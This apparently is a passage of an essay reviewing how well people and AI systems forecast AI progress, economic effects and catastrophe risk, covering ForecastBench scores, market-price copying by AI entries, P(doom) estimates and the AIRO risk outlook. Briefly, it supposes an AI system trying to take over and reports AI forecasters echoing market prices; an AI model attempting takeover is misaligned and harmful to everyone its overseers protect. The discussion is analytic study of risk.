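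Harford also doubts some claims about what AI can do today. In *AI Lessons from Uncle Screwtape*, published on his site in November, Harford (2026) says that AI research reports can be impressive but that he still sees confident inventions, despite what "cheerleaders for AI" tell him. His example is Google's Gemini, which attributed a C. S. Lewis quotation to the wrong work. Such errors are worth knowing about, but they are weak evidence of how fast the systems are improving.

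### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of that improvement with about 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026). He began with his own March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then looked at the formal forecasts he had made since August 2025 for LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, alongside those of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

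| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
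| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

On the first two tests, Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel, so their forecasts were even less accurate than his. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

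The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which earns a Brier penalty of 0.86 out of a possible 1. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

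Todd says he made errors because AI had started improving faster in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued. In Tetlock's study, a crude rule of predicting more of the same beat the experts. It would have worked here too, but only for someone who applied it to the recent rate of improvement.

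He also misjudged the shape of the curve. On many tests, progress from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as progress from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points each time will predict 10% after three more steps. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. (No score can double past 100%, so this works only in the early stages.)

Company leaders were the main group who were too optimistic, "and only a little" in Todd's judgement. He says that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as promised. But the leaders, who had something to sell, were still closer than people with excellent records and nothing to gain, which counts against treating their forecasts as mere advertisements.

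*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also did well. It gave dates and numbers, so people could check it. Progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company reaching annualized revenue of $38bn in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65bn.

Todd's evidence has limits. He scored his own forecasts, and he made only five formal ones, in a hurry. Three results fell within his ranges, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he had predicted. The questions also overlap. If models improve faster than expected, scores in mathematics and programming will rise together, so many of the misses may have the same cause. The superforecasters earned their name on shorter-range questions about world affairs, and 18 months of bad AI forecasts doesn't cancel that record, but it is a good reason not to assume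 that their skill carries over to AI.

### Productivity and jobs

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment from AI by now, and he says there has been none. The one forecast of his that may prove too high is a median of $225bn in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

Many technologists expect AI mainly to replace workers. The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, reports that almost everyone he knows in San Francisco believes this, mostly as "an article of faith". They have been right about the technology, but economists object that a prediction about jobs needs its own argument. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, November 2026) gives the usual objection that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs themselves.

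Economists disagree among themselves too. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of thirty-five did. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says reactions to this view were generally negative, including from friends. He doesn't insist that he is right, and he distinguishes what AI could replace from what it should. He also worries about "certain pockets of the labor market" and links to Stanford research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had declined relative to that of other workers.

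The productivity figures are no easier to interpret. In May 2026 *Bloomberg Businessweek* said American labour productivity had "accelerated noticeably" in recent years, in a passage reproduced on the Bennett School of Public Policy's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026). The same month, the economist Frey (2026) pointed out in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that the headline growth rate of 1.8% at the end of 2025 falls to 0.2% on a measure that excludes the effect of running people and machines harder. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and he thinks we would be lucky if AI matched that.

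Anthropic's scenarios for economic growth vary widely. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), cites rates of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, the last with 12% unemployment. Over ten years, the lowest rate would make an economy 27% bigger and the highest would make it more than four times as big. Coyle complains that studies of this kind cover what AI can supply but seldom what people will want from it, which is close to Harford's point about clean clothes and clean dishes.

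### What humility implies about speed

A forecast that AI will change the economy slowly needs evidence like any other. Humility about forecasting is not a reason to believe it, and Harford doesn't argue that it is.

Two people might both think that AI will most likely take fifteen years to raise productivity as electric motors did. One is confident, and sees only a 10% chance that it will take less than twelve. The other admits to knowing much less, and sees a 10% chance that it will take less than three years and another 10% chance that it will take more than forty. The less certain forecaster therefore thinks both very fast and very slow change are more likely than the confident one does.

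The story of the electric motor doesn't support a prediction of permanently slow change either, because it ended in a surge. An observer in 1915 who looked at two decades of disappointing results and predicted a third would have been wrong. We would expect to see Frey's 0.2% if AI turns out to matter little, but also if companies are still reorganizing to use it, as factories had to do for the electric motor.

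Historical comparisons can also mislead because people facing an uncertain future tend to pick analogies with a reassuring ending, as the historian Tooze (2026) observes in *Against historic normalization*. Harford compared AI investment with the railway manias in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), and quoted the railway historian Andrew Odlyzko, who was unimpressed by the analogy because people at least understood how railways worked. Shell's planners had added scenarios in which the oil crisis came late. Someone who expects AI to change work slowly could do the reverse and work out what they would regret if the change came early.

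## AI systems as forecasters, and the probability of an AI catastrophe

Harford's column of 15 October 2026 is about ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs the test and compares the AI forecasts with human ones. Harford thinks such a test can reveal when language models are bluffing, as Tetlock's questions did with the experts.

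Harford gives the four scores below. The last two columns give the equivalent Brier score and describe a forecaster who would earn it by being equally confident on every question and right exactly as often as they claim.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench score | Brier score | Equally sure and equally reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 | 89% |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 | 89% |
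| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 | 83% |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 | 81% |

### What the scores mean

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call this scale the Brier Index. It is the Brier score with its square root taken and its direction reversed:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$$

Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, which has a square root of 0.5, so they score 50. A perfect forecaster scores 100. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51, so the score isn't the percentage of correct answers.

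Harford explains a score of 68.9 as that of someone who gives a 68.9% chance to events that all happen and a 31.1% chance to events that never do. His arithmetic is right, but this would be a strange forecaster, who always favors the correct outcome but is never confident in it. Someone who says 89% and is right 89% of the time gets the same score and sounds much more useful.

He then says that ordinary people and untuned models are "much closer to the dart-throwing primates than to forecasting perfection". This is true on the index, where ordinary people are about a quarter of the way from 50 to 100, but much of the gap comes from the index's square root. On the plain Brier score, they are 45% of the way from chance to perfection, and superforecasters are about 61% of the way.

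A perfect score may be impossible anyway. Suppose every event in a test really has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% each time has a Brier score of 0.21 and an index of about 54, and nobody can reliably beat that. Sport seems to be a bit like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* cites an analysis in which real-money prediction markets on sport scored only 0.04 Brier points better than always forecasting 50%, which is also an index of 54. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters did 0.13 points better than always forecasting 50%, an index of about 65. Nobody knows the highest achievable index for ForecastBench's questions, but it is surely below 100, so the distance to 100 is a poor measure of anyone's skill.

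(The index also has a technical flaw. On a single question, a forecaster would maximise the expected score by answering 0 or 100 rather than honestly. Kučinskas and colleagues missed this until readers pointed it out. They calculate that the best answer is already close to the honest one with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.)

### Whether AI has caught up

AI systems caught up sooner than most people expected. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. It noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median guess for when AI would beat the human benchmark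 was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026.

The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters what it finds and runs several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. The institute tested whether superforecasters were more accurate than this system and found no good evidence that they were (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results could mean that there is no difference in accuracy, or that there were too few questions to detect one.

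Half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases of, for example, share prices or conflict deaths, and computers have an obvious advantage on these. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and tend to need more judgement about one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on database questions in May. In July Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

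Harford's main caveat is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the institute concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasts, but its complaints are reasonable. In Tetlock's tournament, teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. The same gain here would raise the human score from 68.9 to about 73, well above Cassi's. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the human score already comes from the median of many people's forecasts, and pooling provides part of the benefit of working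 in a team.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price along with each market question, and one older model's answers matched those prices almost perfectly. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that someone who simply repeated the price would have scored about 71 on market questions in August. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above chance, and 68.1 with it.

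This reflects badly on most of the entries, but not on the best one. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Only these two seemed to add information to the market price, and the evidence for either is modest after allowing for the number of entries. The superforecasters could also see the price, and one of them wrote that 36% looked "about right".

Dominus also explains why the human score keeps changing, even though the 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts on one day in July 2024. Their market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions back into everyone's score, and the pool had become harder. Their overall score was 70.6 in March, and Harford's 68.9 probably reflects the same adjustment. A fall in the human score from one month to the next therefore doesn't show that the humans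 forecast any worse, though the gap between humans and machines on a given day is still meaningful.

The obvious remedy is to have humans and machines answer the same questions at the same time. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, says Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to such a contest and heard nothing back. Metaculus already runs one, though, between ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

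| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with how much scores vary between questions (p = 0.935). Individually, the best humans are still ahead, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But the professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and only six in the summer. In a separate contest open to everyone, the summer Metaculus Cup, a bot was leading on 20 August. That leaderboard helped to change the mind of de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

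Hatch objects that Metaculus professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and the questions are all short-range. Still, this contest avoids the outdated baseline that worries Harford, and its result is nearly the same as ForecastBench's. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are about as good as very good humans, and it is still unclear whether they are better.

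Good Judgment's favourite counterexample is forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on these decisions and found that it matched the market but did not beat it. Good Judgment replies that its superforecasters do beat the market, and that before the September 2025 meeting they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But when the Fed cut rates, their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's. It would take many such decisions to show an edge, and a single wrong forecast at 100% would carry a penalty of a full point.

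### What Harford fears losing

His other two caveats would apply even to a perfect system. Powerful companies control these systems, and Harford, quoting Véliz, worries that the surest way to predict what people will do is to make them do it. A forecast can also change events without bad intent. If everyone trusts a system that gives a bank a 60% chance of failing, depositors will withdraw their money and the bank will fail.

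The second concern is that people who get a forecast from an AI skip the thinking behind it, just as people who have a chatbot write their essay never learn what they think. Harford values that thinking for the same reasons he valued the conversation at Shell. But this is only a reason to do some forecasting by hand. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so most organisations never hired one and would not lose this thinking by using AI. Organisations that want to do the thinking and also use AI could make their own forecasts before looking at the AI's.

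Alexander is more worried about questions on AI itself, because he says AI forecasters, like human ones, keep underestimating it. One of his examples is from the summer of 2026, when the best forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. This weakness matters for Harford's next subject, the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Why nobody can score P(doom)

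On 22 October Harford discussed P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began as an inside joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s. It reached the newspapers again when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, tweeted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that 10% is "not unreasonable". He has also said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, and Harford agrees with him about that.

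Tetlock's method requires a definite event and a deadline. Many P(doom) figures have neither, and estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports that 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

Hubinger's forecast does have a definite event and a deadline, but it is hard to judge by its outcome. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be around to record it. If humanity is still here in ten years, his 10% will get a Brier penalty of 0.01 and a sceptic's 0.1% will get a penalty of almost zero, so both will look like excellent forecasters. Survival was 90% likely on Hubinger's view and 99.9% likely on the sceptic's, so surviving the ten years will shift the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only 1.11. Tetlock could tell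 good forecasters from bad ones because he had thousands of their answers, whereas this comparison has only one answer from each forecaster.

The Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, is an attempt to get round this, and Harford discusses it under a slightly different name. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading AI models each estimate the chance of various disasters, and the institute takes the median. Each model does its own web research, and they repeat the exercise weekly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline question is whether a catastrophe will kill at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. These were the answers at the launch in September, next to those of human experts:

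| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, catastrophe caused by AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts, catastrophe caused by AI | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, catastrophe from any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Human experts, catastrophe from any cause | not given | 4.2% | 10% |

Harford gives the models' forecast of an AI catastrophe as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure is lower than the one at launch, perhaps because the models had changed their forecasts by the time he looked. The models also disagree, and their 2050 forecasts range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

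He also complains that talk of AI doom distracts us from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The numbers he quotes don't support this. AI accounts for most of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2050 in the AI models' forecasts, and nearly half in the human experts'. These forecasts may be wrong, but someone who believed them would want AI to get more attention than any other single danger.

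Harford likes that AIRO also covers smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Enough of these will either happen or fail to happen for people to score the forecasts. That is an improvement, but it helps with forecasting extinction only if small and large disasters have similar causes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters most often expected the smaller ones to come from cyberattacks and from AI errors in critical infrastructure. Someone could predict those well without being able to predict whether an AI system will ever try to take over.

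The median expert in that survey gives a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. Forecasters who expect slow progress will therefore tend to give lower odds of disaster, and Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### The tournament of 2022

Tetlock and his colleagues had already put the same problem to humans. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They forecast alone at first, then in teams, and read one another's arguments. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers scored people partly on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, which doesn't directly measure how well they predict the future.

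The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3.9%, according to the organisers' figures as quoted by a listener to the podcast The Studies Show. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. A follow-up with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, did no more to narrow it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

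Siding with the superforecasters is harder now than it was in 2022, when they had the track record, because they turned out to have underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Someone who is wrong about how fast AI improves can still be right that it won't kill us. The tournament's main lesson is that careful people with plenty of time and the same arguments in front of them could not agree to within a factor of ten.

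### Whether the numbers are any use

One reason for the disagreement is the lack of a reference class, a set of similar past cases to count. The Cosmos Institute contrasts P(doom) with John Graunt's 1662 estimate that 36 of every 100 children in London died before the age of six. Graunt, a merchant, used parish records, and anyone could check his arithmetic. *Forecasting AI Overview*, however, uses historical catastrophes and extinctions as a rough reference class. These give a forecaster a starting point, but none of them involved a machine that could plan, so the estimate depends mostly on how far the forecaster decides to move from that starting point.

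Harford's own doubts are more about what the estimates are for. He wants serious conversations about how to regulate AI and how to stop it killing everyone, and suspects that swapping P(doom) estimates is a "ritual" that doesn't lead to them. The mainframe company similarly had a good forecast for the wrong question. His doubts have some merit, because two people with a P(doom) of 10% may fear completely different events and want opposite policies.

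Others think bad numbers are worse than none. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. That's a fair question, because a government that refuses to name a number and does nothing is still acting as though the risk is small or nothing would help. A stated figure at least gives critics something to dispute.

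A rough figure can be enough to act on, too. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many official risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would normally require steps to reduce it. Hubinger's 10% is spread over ten years, but it refers to a catastrophe affecting everyone on Earth. Precautions seem justified whether the true figure is 7% or 15%.

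Harford argues that P(doom) can't be scored and often serves no purpose, but that doesn't resolve this. His own example of Irving Fisher, who staked everything on one forecast, counts against him, because anyone who dismisses AI risk on the grounds that the estimates are poor is doing much the same.

Precaution still requires some idea of what would help. Suppose a safety law would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. It would save about 80 million lives on average at Hubinger's 10%, and about 3 million at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it would be very valuable on either estimate. A law that had no effect would save nobody, however high the risk. The law's effect therefore matters at least as much as P(doom) itself, and forecasters would have to estimate how passing the law would change the risk. AIRO's launch paper includes some preliminary forecasts of this kind. But Alexander reports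 that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to think top superforecasters are still better than AI systems at conditional questions.
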